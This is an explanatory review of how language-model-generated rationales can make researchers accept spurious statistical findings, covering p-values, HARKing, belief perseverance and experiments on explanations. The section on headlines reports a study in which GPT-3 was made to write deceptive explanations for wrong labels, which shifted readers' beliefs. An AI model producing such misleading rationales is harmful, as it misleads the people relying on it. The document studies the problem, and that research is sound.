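# Plausible explanations and spurious findings: how language-model rationales affect researchers' judgement, and how to weigh an explanation against the statistics

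## What is a spurious finding, and where does a generated explanation enter?

A *spurious finding* is a pattern in data that reflects chance, bias or selection rather than the relation researchers take it to show. Every field that works with noisy data produces some. A drug may seem to help because the patients who took it were younger than those who did not. A personality trait may seem to predict income because someone compared forty traits with income and one happened to correlate with it in that sample.

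Researchers commonly use two aids to decide whether to believe a result. One is a statistical test, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. The other is a *rationale*, a written explanation of the result by a person or a program. In the sciences, a rationale usually describes a *mechanism*, the chain of causes by which one thing supposedly produces another. Writing a good rationale used to take time and some knowledge of the field. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now generate one in seconds for nearly any result, real or not.

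### P-values and false positives

The standard test starts by assuming there is no effect, for example that the drug does nothing or that the trait has no link with income. Statisticians call this assumption the *null hypothesis*. The *p-value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05.

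When there is no effect, a properly conducted test still gives p below 0.05 about one time in twenty. A researcher who then rejects the null hypothesis has a *false positive* (Type I error). Spurious findings can also have causes other than chance. If the patients who took the drug were younger than those who did not, their age could explain their better results, and a bigger study of the same kind would give a smaller p-value for the same mistake.

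The calculation of a p-value assumes that chance alone was operating, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean there is a 3% chance that the result is a fluke. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a statement of the American Statistical Association, also rejects this reading, along with the idea that a p-value is the probability that the hypothesis is true. It adds that a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation makes many other assumptions, including that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. A very small p-value may therefore mean that the null hypothesis is false,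 or that someone picked the result because its p-value was small.

Experts also misinterpret statistical significance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians. In one study, 70 academic psychologists judged six false statements about a result with p = 0.01, and 60% to 86% of them accepted each of three statements. In another, two questions asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or makes it probable, and only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists answered both correctly. The studies differ too much to average, and some of their questions were faulty, but the same errors recur across professions and levels of training. Another misunderstanding listed in the review, that rejecting the null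 hypothesis affirms the theory that led to the test, bears directly on rationales.

### Twenty blood markers

In an invented example, a hospital team wants to know why some older patients become confused after surgery (postoperative delirium). The team takes blood from 200 patients before their operations, measures 20 markers (substances whose level may reflect some process in the body) and records who becomes delirious afterwards. It then runs one statistical test per marker. Nineteen of the markers show no significant difference between the two groups, but marker 7 is higher in the patients who became delirious, with p = 0.03.

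Someone on the team asks a language model why a high level of marker 7 would lead to delirium. The reply is fluent and well organised, and it gives the team a mechanism to go with the p-value. According to the reply, surgery injures tissue, which sets off inflammation throughout the body. The inflammation makes the barrier between blood and brain leakier, so immune cells and signalling molecules get through and disturb the brain networks that sustain attention. A patient with a high level of marker 7 goes into the operation with an immune system that is already activated.

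Suppose, however, that none of the 20 markers has anything to do with delirium. Each test then has a 95% chance of staying above the 0.05 line, and if the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 stay above it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The chance that at least one marker comes out "significant" is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. Even for a p-value as low as the team's 0.03 the chance is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, about 46%. Real blood markers are not independent, since many of them rise and fall together. That brings the figures down somewhat, though nowhere near 5% unless the markers are almost copies of one another.

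The set-up is close to real research. Lozano-Vicario, García-Hermoso and colleagues (2023), in *Biomarkers of delirium risk in older adults*, reviewed 32 studies and tabulated about sixty markers, roughly three-quarters of which only a single study had examined. The mechanism is also realistic. Leng, Maze and Barreto Chang (2025), in *Emerging biomarkers of postoperative delirium at the intersection of neuroinflammation and neurodegeneration*, describe much the same chain from surgery to inflammation to a leaky barrier, though they acknowledge that some of its links are poorly understood. The literature would also have provided material for a rationale if marker 7 had been low in the delirious patients. In Lozano-Vicario and colleagues' table, four studies linked delirium to higher levels of interleukin-6, a much-studied inflammatory signal, and three found no link, while one study tied delirium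 to *lower* levels of several other immune signals.

Testing many variables is one form of *selection*, which means trying several analyses or variables and reporting those that came out well. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how selection changes the error rate by simulating experiments on random numbers, where there was no real effect. If a researcher measures two related outcomes and reports whichever of them (or their average) is significant, the false-positive rate is 9.5% instead of the nominal 5%. If the researcher adds ten observations per group when the first test is not significant, the rate is 7.7%. Combining four such practices raises it to 61%.

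They also did it with real people. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The data were genuine and the test was legitimate, but a song cannot change a person's date of birth. The effect came from choices that the write-up initially left out. Simmons and colleagues think researchers make such choices because they want a result and face many decisions with no clearly right answer, not out of malice.

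### HARKing

Besides hiding failed tests through selection, researchers can hide when they formed a hypothesis. Kerr (1998) named this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". The researcher forms a hypothesis after seeing the results but presents it as if they had held it beforehand. The team would be HARKing if its paper opened with inflammation, cited the work on leaky barriers, announced the hypothesis that marker 7 predicts delirium, and only then reported p = 0.03. Even if every citation were accurate, readers would wrongly think the hypothesis had faced a test it could have failed.

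Forming a hypothesis from data is ordinary science, but presenting it as if it came before the data is a fault, known as HARKing. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 54% admitted to it. Kerr lists twelve possible harms, the first being that HARKing turns false positives into "hard-to-eradicate theory".

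Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, thinks the charges against HARKing are exaggerated. He imagines a study in which students who eat an apple a day report better moods. The researcher then looks for a reason and finds earlier theory that vitamin C improves mood and earlier evidence that apples contain plenty of it. Readers can judge how plausible the apple hypothesis is from that earlier material alone, then use the new result to raise or lower their estimate. For Rubin, it doesn't matter when the researcher thought of the hypothesis, but readers must not count the result twice, once to make the hypothesis plausible and again to support it. Such double counting is the danger in *accommodation*, which means fitting an explanation to a known result rather than predicting it. Kerr had already considered this defence and doubted that anyone who knows the result can still judge fairly how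 plausible the hypothesis was without it.

Rubin is right that an argument from earlier evidence is not weakened by when it was made. But in his example the researcher measured "a variety of different outcome variables", and mood was the one that improved. Even if the case for vitamin C is good, readers cannot tell how surprising that improvement is unless they know how many outcomes the researcher measured. The same is true of marker 7, which was one of twenty markers.

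### Plausible text and true text

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers first fit it to a very large body of writing (pretraining) so that it generates text like what people write. They then adjust it in post-training, often to make its answers more accurate.

Text that resembles the training text can be false, even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Apart from small correction terms, a pretrained model's error rate in generating is at least twice its error rate in sorting. Sorting is hard where the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to give false answers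 about at least 20% of birthdays. These errors look like correct answers. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it was known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Post-training reduces such errors, but the usual way of scoring models encourages them. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that training can reward a confident fabrication more than an admission of ignorance.

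False statements may be the smaller worry in a rationale, since readers can look them up. Everything the reply about marker 7 says about inflammation might be true, and the reply would still explain the result wrongly, because the result was due to chance and needs no biological explanation. A model that knows more biology will make fewer mistakes about the blood-brain barrier, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether the marker 7 result reflects a real effect.

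### Where a rationale can enter

A generated explanation can enter as early as when the team chooses what to measure, before there are any data. A model might have proposed marker 7 at that stage and given reasons. The result could then have counted against the proposal, and if the team had tested only marker 7, nobody would need to discount p = 0.03 for nineteen other tests.

In the example, the model comes in later, to interpret the result, and the question already assumes that marker 7 leads to delirium. Interpretation also overlaps with decisions about the analysis. Simmons and colleagues checked when researchers in about 30 psychology articles threw out reaction times as "too fast", and found cut-offs from 100 to 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Each of these rules is defensible, and a model could write a justification for any of them.

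When the team writes its paper, the rationale goes into the introduction, where it may amount to HARKing, or into the discussion, which is quite normal. *Inflammatory Biomarkers and Delirium Severity in Critically Ill Adults*, an August 2026 study of 267 intensive-care patients, is an example of the second use. An exploratory analysis linked C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, to later delirium. The discussion describes the findings as "biologically plausible" and sets out a mechanism much like the one above. There is no sign that this finding is spurious, and the paper labels it exploratory, but the same explanation could equally well follow a spurious finding.

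The reviewer comes last, and may see the p-value and the mechanism without learning about the other nineteen markers. Wasserstein and Lazar hold that no one can draw valid conclusions without knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose which to report. A reviewer who asks a model whether the finding makes sense gets a second rationale but still lacks that information.

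At each of these points, researchers can mistake an explanation of the finding for evidence that the finding is real. The explanation offers a reason why marker 7 would be associated with delirium, assuming the two are associated. Evidence that they are would be a result more likely if the association exists than if it does not, such as the same association in a new group of patients. The model had no data from new patients, only the team's result in the prompt and whatever it had retained of the literature from training. Earlier studies of marker 7, if there are any, are evidence, but they were evidence before anyone asked for a rationale. Even a real association would not show that the proposed mechanism is correct. *Postoperative Delirium Across the Perioperative Pathway* describes the changes in inflammatory markers around surgery as nonspecific, with age, kidney function and the operation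 itself complicating their interpretation.

Whether the rationale changes what the team believes about marker 7 is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between researchers and the students or online volunteers who often stand in for them in experiments. Judging whether it *should* change their belief requires reasoning about probability. Someone who knew about all twenty tests, and how easily a model produces such a rationale, would need a reason to be more confident after reading it.

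## Why does having an explanation make a finding harder to reject?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how explaining something changes people's belief in it, mostly with undergraduates and online volunteers. Their results suggest how an explanation could affect the team's judgement of marker 7. Once the team members have a story that leads from surgery through inflammation to a leaky barrier, they can easily picture a patient this happens to. They then pay more attention to facts that fit the story and less to other ways the result could have come about, including chance. If they later learn that the result was a fluke, they still have the story, and a high level of marker 7 still seems as if it should lead to delirium. Different experiments support different steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

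### Explaining and confidence

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after being asked to explain or imagine it. Koehler proposes that people can't explain a hypothesis without temporarily assuming it is true. While they assume it, they describe the problem in its terms, judge the evidence by how well the hypothesis fits, and look for information that bears on it, all at the expense of alternatives. If so, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it. The team set itself such a task when it asked why a high level of marker 7 would lead to delirium.

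People who only read an explanation become more confident too. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, showed 130 online volunteers five claims about history, health and social policy, for example that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. About half also read a few sentences explaining each claim. Their average confidence was 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 59 for those who saw only the claims, and it was higher for every claim.

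The 11-point increase may be reasonable. According to the quarantine explanation, uninfected people mostly stayed at home, which would make the claim more probable. But the volunteers also seem to have judged the person explaining to be more reliable. In a second experiment, with 52 people, a character called Dave made the claims in a dialogue. Readers who saw Dave explain them rated him a more reliable source (58 against 45), and this perceived reliability statistically accounted for around 90% of the link between explanation and confidence. The same people gave both ratings, so the 90% is weak evidence of cause by itself. In a later experiment, however, Tešić and Hahn varied the explainer's reliability directly, and confidence changed with it. Trusting someone more because they can explain a claim is sensible if people can usually explain only what they know about. But a language model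 can explain nearly anything, so its ability to explain a result is little evidence that the result is real.

An explanation may persuade partly through its *fluency*, which is how easily people read and take in a text, whether or not it is true. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Both true and false statements became more credible to the students when repeated in every session, and later researchers have reproduced this effect many times. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people were more inclined to judge the easily readable ones true. Participants had little else to go on when judging these one-line claims. A team with a p-value and nineteen other tests to consider has more information, so fluency may count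 for less there.

### Mechanism and covariation

An explanation can also change which evidence people look for and how much weight they give it. In *The Role of Covariation versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995) asked people what they would need to know to find the cause of an event, such as John's accident on Route 7 the day before. People mostly asked about mechanisms, such as whether John was drunk or something was wrong with the car. They asked less often about *covariation*, meaning whether a possible cause and the effect tend to occur together, such as whether other drivers had accidents there too.

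A mechanism usually implies some covariation, so perhaps people were asking for statistics in another form. Johnson and Ahn (2017) describe how the original study tested this in their review chapter, *Causal Mechanisms*. One group rated how strong a covariation was implied by a statement like "John does not know how to drive". A second group then judged what had caused an accident. Some were given that statement, and others a purely statistical one of equal rated strength, that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. Those given the mechanism were much more inclined to blame the cause in question.

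But John's accident had certainly happened, and participants only had to find its cause, whereas the marker 7 team must decide whether there is anything to explain. Five later experiments with 1,730 people, reported in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022), come closer to the team's situation. Participants read about a survey of 160 coastal residents and saw a table showing how often people raising twins had detected an approaching tsunami early. Some also read an invented mechanism, in which parents of twins become good at noticing small differences because they see two very similar things side by side every day, and so pick up subtle signs of a tsunami.

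In the first experiment, this mechanism raised the rating of "because they are raising twins" as an explanation from 4.6 to 5.3 on a nine-point scale. It also raised ratings of whether there was a causal relationship. The covariation shown in the table had a much larger effect. Between the weakest and the strongest covariation, explanation ratings rose from 3.0 to 6.4 and causal ratings from 2.4 to 6.9. So people did not let a plausible mechanism override the data, at least when they had a clear table in front of them and had just practised reading such tables.

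Participants who read the mechanism also read that the researchers had it in mind when they designed the survey, while the comparison group read that the researchers had no particular hypothesis. Some of the increase could therefore be reasonable credit for a successful prediction. But a vaguer version, in which the researchers also expected a link but gave only a sketchy pathway, had no significant effect in one experiment, and in the next it raised explanation ratings but not causal ones. The detailed steps therefore appear to account for some of the increase, and a language model can supply such steps on request.

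Johnson and Ahn give the example of a 2002 trial in which duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases, compared with 60% for freezing. They suggest that many people would doubt this result until they heard the trial researchers' explanation that the tape irritates the skin and so provokes an immune response, which clears the virus that caused the wart. But Oganesyan, Sivesind and Dellavalle (2021), summarising a 2012 review of wart treatments in *From the Cochrane Library*, report that trials of clear duct tape found no advantage over placebo. The confidence interval was wide (a cure rate anywhere from half to four times that of placebo), so the tape may still have some effect, but the immune explanation would sound equally plausible if it had none.

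A mechanism can also make the same statistics more persuasive. Johnson and Ahn cite experiments by Fugelsang and Thompson (2000), in which learning that two things covary raised belief in a causal link more when a plausible mechanism connected them. The increase was larger for severed brake lines and a car accident, for example, than for a flat tyre and a car that won't start. This is often good reasoning, because people know from experience that cars need brakes. It goes wrong when the mechanism seems plausible only because someone looked for one after seeing the result.

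### The firefighter experiments

Psychologists test whether an explanation makes a finding harder to reject by showing people evidence and then telling them it was fake, which gives them good reason to reject the finding. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task. The researchers then told the students that they had fixed the feedback in advance and at random. The students still rated their own ability partly by that feedback, an effect known as *belief perseverance*.

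Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether the same holds for a belief about how two variables are related, which is what most research findings are. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford undergraduates read about two trainee firefighters, one who later succeeded and one who failed, and saw each trainee's answers to a test of preference for risky or cautious choices. The successful trainee was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. All 60 wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Forty then read a debriefing, which said that the experimenters had made up the information, had given other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the true relationship. A control group of ten other students never saw the cases.

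Finally, everyone estimated how often successful and failed firefighters make risky choices. Among students who got no debriefing, those who read the pro-risk cases put successful firefighters 52 percentage points above failed ones, and those who read the pro-caution cases put them 14 points below, a gap of 66 points between the two groups. Because the cases were assigned at random, a fully effective debriefing would have closed the gap. After the debriefing it was still 37 points (36 above against 1 below), or 57% of the original. On two other measures, predictions about new trainees and about new test questions, 71% of the gap remained. The debriefed pro-caution group's estimate of 1 point below was also still far from that of the control group, which read no cases and put successful firefighters 25.5 points above.

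With 10 or 20 students in each group, the first experiment could easily have missed a real drop in belief after debriefing, and the average answers did move a good deal. Anderson and colleagues' conclusion that the beliefs survived "virtually intact" rests on the drop not being statistically significant, so it is too strong. The drop was significant in their second experiment, which had 60 students in six groups of ten. Only some of those students wrote an explanation before the debriefing, so the experiment also tested the role of explaining. The table gives the gap, calculated from the group averages, between students who had read pro-risk cases and students who had read pro-caution cases. The brackets show each gap as a share of the gap among students who weren't debriefed.

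| Measure | No debriefing, no explanation | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices of successful minus failed firefighters (percentage points) | 111 | 74 (67%) | 54 (48%) |
| Predicted success of four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |
| The same difference in risky choices on five new test questions (percentage points) | 81 | 68 (84%) | 36 (45%) |

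Students who had explained the relationship kept more of their belief on every measure. The difference was significant for the three measures combined, but not for the first measure alone. The study had no group that wrote an explanation and received no debriefing, so we can't tell whether explaining protected the belief against the debriefing or had made it stronger beforehand. Either way, a team would have about as much trouble giving up a finding it had explained.

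The students understood the debriefing and could describe it accurately afterwards. But they still believed the relationship they had explained was the true one, and thought it didn't matter that the cases were fake. One who had read the pro-risk cases warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Other students explained that careful firefighters succeed because they weigh the dangers, while reckless ones plunge in and put lives at risk.

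Keeping such a belief is sometimes reasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that fake data can remind people of real evidence or make them notice a mechanism that does exist. A student might remember a true story about a brave firefighter, and the debriefing gives no reason to disregard it. Considered individually, then, few of the students made an obvious error. But the two groups moved in opposite directions from what they would otherwise have thought, so at least one group moved the wrong way. Marker 7 is similar, since the literature on inflammation would have supplied reasons for either a high or a low level.

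Several experiments with different materials have reproduced perseverance after debriefing, but the extra effect of being told to explain is less secure. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) say that instructions to explain often had no detectable effect on perseverance. The firefighter results partly support this, because students who wrote nothing still kept between 15% and 48% of the gap. In the first firefighter experiment, students who gave a general reason why risk or caution would help a firefighter kept more of their belief than those who merely restated the cases, but in the second this correlation was weaker and no longer significant. Anderson and colleagues could reply that people explain things to themselves without being told to, so the instruction adds little. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a group given no instruction would then be explaining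 too.

### Explanations people write and explanations they receive

The firefighter students came up with their own explanations, while the marker 7 team was given one. Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, compared these two situations in three experiments. In the first, some participants wrote explanations for the outcomes of events and others read explanations that Davies provided. After Davies discredited the outcomes, the writers still believed in them significantly more than the readers did.

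One possible reason is that people find their own explanations better. Davies therefore ran a second experiment with high-quality explanations, which participants judged superior to the ones people wrote themselves. The writers' beliefs still persisted more. The third experiment gave the same result with hypothetical outcomes and added a clue about the cause: after writing an explanation, people could produce fewer reasons *against* the outcome than after reading one. This fits Koehler's view that explaining a hypothesis comes at the expense of its rivals. It also fits Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, who propose that belief depends on how readily arguments for one side come to mind compared with arguments for the other. (Anderson also tested the obvious remedy of having people explain the opposite result.)

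This seems reassuring about language models at first. If researchers give up a discredited finding more easily after reading a rationale than after writing one, having a model write it could even help. The quality of the text also matters less than one might fear, since better explanations did not make up for the lack of effort.

Readers' advantage over writers may not apply to research teams. In Davies's first experiment, writers and readers did not differ in this way when nobody discredited the outcomes. The third experiment did find a difference for hypothetical outcomes, but the marker 7 team believes its result is real. Most research teams never get a debriefing that tells them a result like marker 7 was a fluke. They have to suspect it themselves, so the situation in which readers had the advantage may never arise.

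The right comparison also depends on what the team would have done otherwise. If its members would have worked out a mechanism themselves, a generated one may leave them less attached to the finding than their own would have. If none of them knew enough immunology to write one, the fair comparison is between reading an explanation and having none, and there Tešić and Hahn found that the explanation increased confidence. The effects of reading an explanation can also last. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky found that when corrections of common myths included more explanatory detail, people kept the accurate beliefs for longer.

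Finally, researchers rarely just read what a model writes. They choose the question, ask for a second version, cut a paragraph, add references and rewrite the text for the discussion section of a paper. By then they have done much of the work that distinguished Davies's writers from the readers. Their beliefs may well persist as the writers' did, but this is a guess, because Davies studied people who either wrote or read explanations, not people who did both.

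### Irrelevant neuroscience

Scientific language can make even an explanation that explains nothing seem better. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of real psychological phenomena, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the result. Half of the explanations also included neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the added neuroscience was that brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

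Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise results in which all groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 neuroscience experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

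Independent laboratories have replicated the main effect several times. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students, and in the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and circular explanations. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that readers were more satisfied by longer explanations, and that neuroscience increased satisfaction independently of length. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect varied a good deal between studies and was stronger on how satisfied people felt than on how convincing they found the material.

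Neuroscience text seems to make an explanation more persuasive, but pictures of brains seem to add very little. A 2008 experiment had suggested that a picture of a brain makes the text beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result and failed. They then repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. In work by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, students were likewise no more impressed when brain scans accompanied the neuroscience text.

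Väth and colleagues' own results are mixed. They gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen over many years, and these students rated the good explanation lower when it contained neuroscience (0.28 against 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2). Their preregistered online experiment, with 430 people and 18 phenomena, found the usual effect. It appeared mostly among people with less expertise, which agrees with the 2008 result for experts.

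Expertise therefore offers some protection against irrelevant jargon in one's own field. The marker 7 team faces a different problem, because the statements about inflammation in its rationale are relevant and may all be correct, and an immunologist would find no circular reasoning in it. The neuroscience experiments also differ from the team's situation in that participants judged how good an explanation was and could take for granted that the phenomenon existed.

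### Scientists and unexpected data

Few experiments have looked at how working scientists treat data that conflict with an explanation they already hold. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) studied scientists as they discussed results in their laboratory meetings, then gave students a simulated research task with similar features. Johnson and Ahn report that both groups were more likely to discount data that contradicted an existing causal theory than data that agreed with it. The scientists were at first reluctant to treat unexpected results as real, but when the same results recurred, most of this reluctance faded and they changed their theories. The students behaved in much the same way.

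This initial doubt is often justified, because experiments do fail for technical reasons and one odd result should not overturn a well-supported theory. The scientists' theories also predated the data. A researcher who reads a rationale after a first, chance result has a theory with much less support, and we can only infer from this study that such a theory would produce the same reluctance.

If an explanation does make a finding harder to reject, the effect would show when the marker 7 team measures a second group of 200 patients and finds nothing. Someone who thinks of the marker as a sign of an activated immune system can explain that away by saying that the new patients were healthier, the laboratory used a different test, or the nurses drew the blood too early. Someone who thinks of it as the one success in twenty attempts would have expected to find nothing.

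## Do explanations written by language models sway the people who read them?

In most experiments so far, people who read a model's explanation of an answer accepted the answer more often than people who saw the answer alone. This tended to happen with wrong answers as well as right ones. The harm depends on how often the answer is wrong, and in some experiments the overall accuracy of people's decisions hardly changed. The readers were online volunteers, medical students and people who screen entries to an innovation competition. None was a researcher deciding whether a finding was real, so the results apply to the marker 7 team only by inference.

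### Headlines and everyday questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, collected 11,780 ratings of true and false news headlines from 589 online volunteers. The volunteers rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), got feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. For 289 volunteers, the feedback was just a label, "true" or "false". The other 300 also read a short explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the feedback was wrong. The researchers produced explanations for the wrong labels by having GPT-3 continue the words "This is TRUE because" after a false headline, or "This is FALSE because" after a true one. The marker 7 team did something similar when it asked why a high level of the marker would lead to delirium.

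Wrong labels had a large effect even without an explanation, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.72 in the researchers' regression. Explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. So about 70% of the shift came from the label and 30% from the explanation.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the difference may only mean that people who start out roughly right have further to move when misled. In exploratory analyses, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points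 lower when the explanation did not logically support the label. Readers' sensitivity to bad logic would be little help with marker 7, where the argument from inflammation to delirium is coherent.

The researchers checked the explanations before using them, which is hard to do well. A 2024 preprint of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also covered trivia. One of its example items wrongly counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The published version reports only the headlines.

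A model can also generate arguments both for and against the same answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, for both the correct and the wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's rationale for "bedroom" was that a bedroom is a private space, and its rationale against was that people in many households share one. Neither rationale adds evidence about the person in the question. Online volunteers then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the averages over the two sets of questions.

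| Rationale shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Against the answer | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Both | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Readers rated wrong answers nearly half a point more plausible when they came with a supporting rationale. They rated correct answers less plausible, perhaps because arguing for something obvious suggests that it is open to doubt. The gap between correct and wrong answers therefore shrank from almost two points to about one. Opposing rationales lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than a point, a bigger effect than supporting rationales had on either correct or wrong answers.

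The ratings without rationales came from different volunteers in an earlier study, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. For supporting rationales, the overall change in ratings also fell just short of significance in one of the two question sets. Still, the questions were about everyday life, which almost everyone knows well.

### Screening innovations and diagnosing patients

Many professional judgements have no correct answer to check them against. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Evaluators worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Over 3,002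 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting an entry.

An earlier working paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, separates the effect of the rationale from that of the recommendation. When the AI recommended rejection on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, evaluators who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. For objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts, the rationale made no significant difference. The 72 experts responded much like the 156 community screeners, though "expert" here meant an MIT Solve employee, sponsor or reviewer.

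Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. This suggests that rationales don't make people generally credulous, since the evaluators might then have believed the applicants more too and passed more entries. Instead, they deferred to the AI's verdict, and on subjective criteria they deferred more when it came with a rationale. The team's question about marker 7 assumed that the association was real, so the rationale supported that verdict. If the team had asked why the result might be a fluke, the same deference could have led them to doubt the association.

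It is less clear how often evaluators were wrong to defer. Lane and colleagues found that rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than bare recommendations did. They also suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that rationales lead people to reject unconventional entries with high potential. Accounts of the experiment differ on whether rationales helped at all. In the 2025 paper, people screened better with either kind of AI assistance than they did alone. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on what appears to be a later version, quotes the researchers as finding an improvement only from bare recommendations.

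Medical cases do have right answers, so a researcher can count the mistakes. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 real cases each. The students estimated the probability of each diagnosis before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, and earned more for accurate estimates. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an explanation of it. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The average effect should therefore be

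$$0.734 \times 4.3 - 0.266 \times 4.6 \approx 1.9$$

percentage points. The paper gives a net gain of 3.2 points, which is roughly the first term without the harm subtracted. On these figures, explanations help as long as the advice is right more than about 52% of the time. GPT-4's diagnoses cleared that bar easily. A significant result picked from twenty tests may not.

The students behaved as if explained advice were 88% reliable when it was right and 79% reliable when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they trusted both too much. Students who had been unsure of the diagnosis changed most, losing 14.4 points when the explained advice was wrong and gaining 13.8 when it was right. The students had also underestimated by 23% how persuasive the explained advice would be.

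Explanations seem to help more when they come from other people. Khanna and colleagues contrast their result with that of Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), who found that explanations helped accurate information spread from person to person, largely because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. GPT-4's explanations were about equally rich whether its diagnosis was right or wrong.

### Automation bias

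*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough. It could explain part of these results, since the readers usually knew the advice came from an AI. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this bias in a task that involved only checking. They asked 162 online volunteers to verify answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article as a PDF, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

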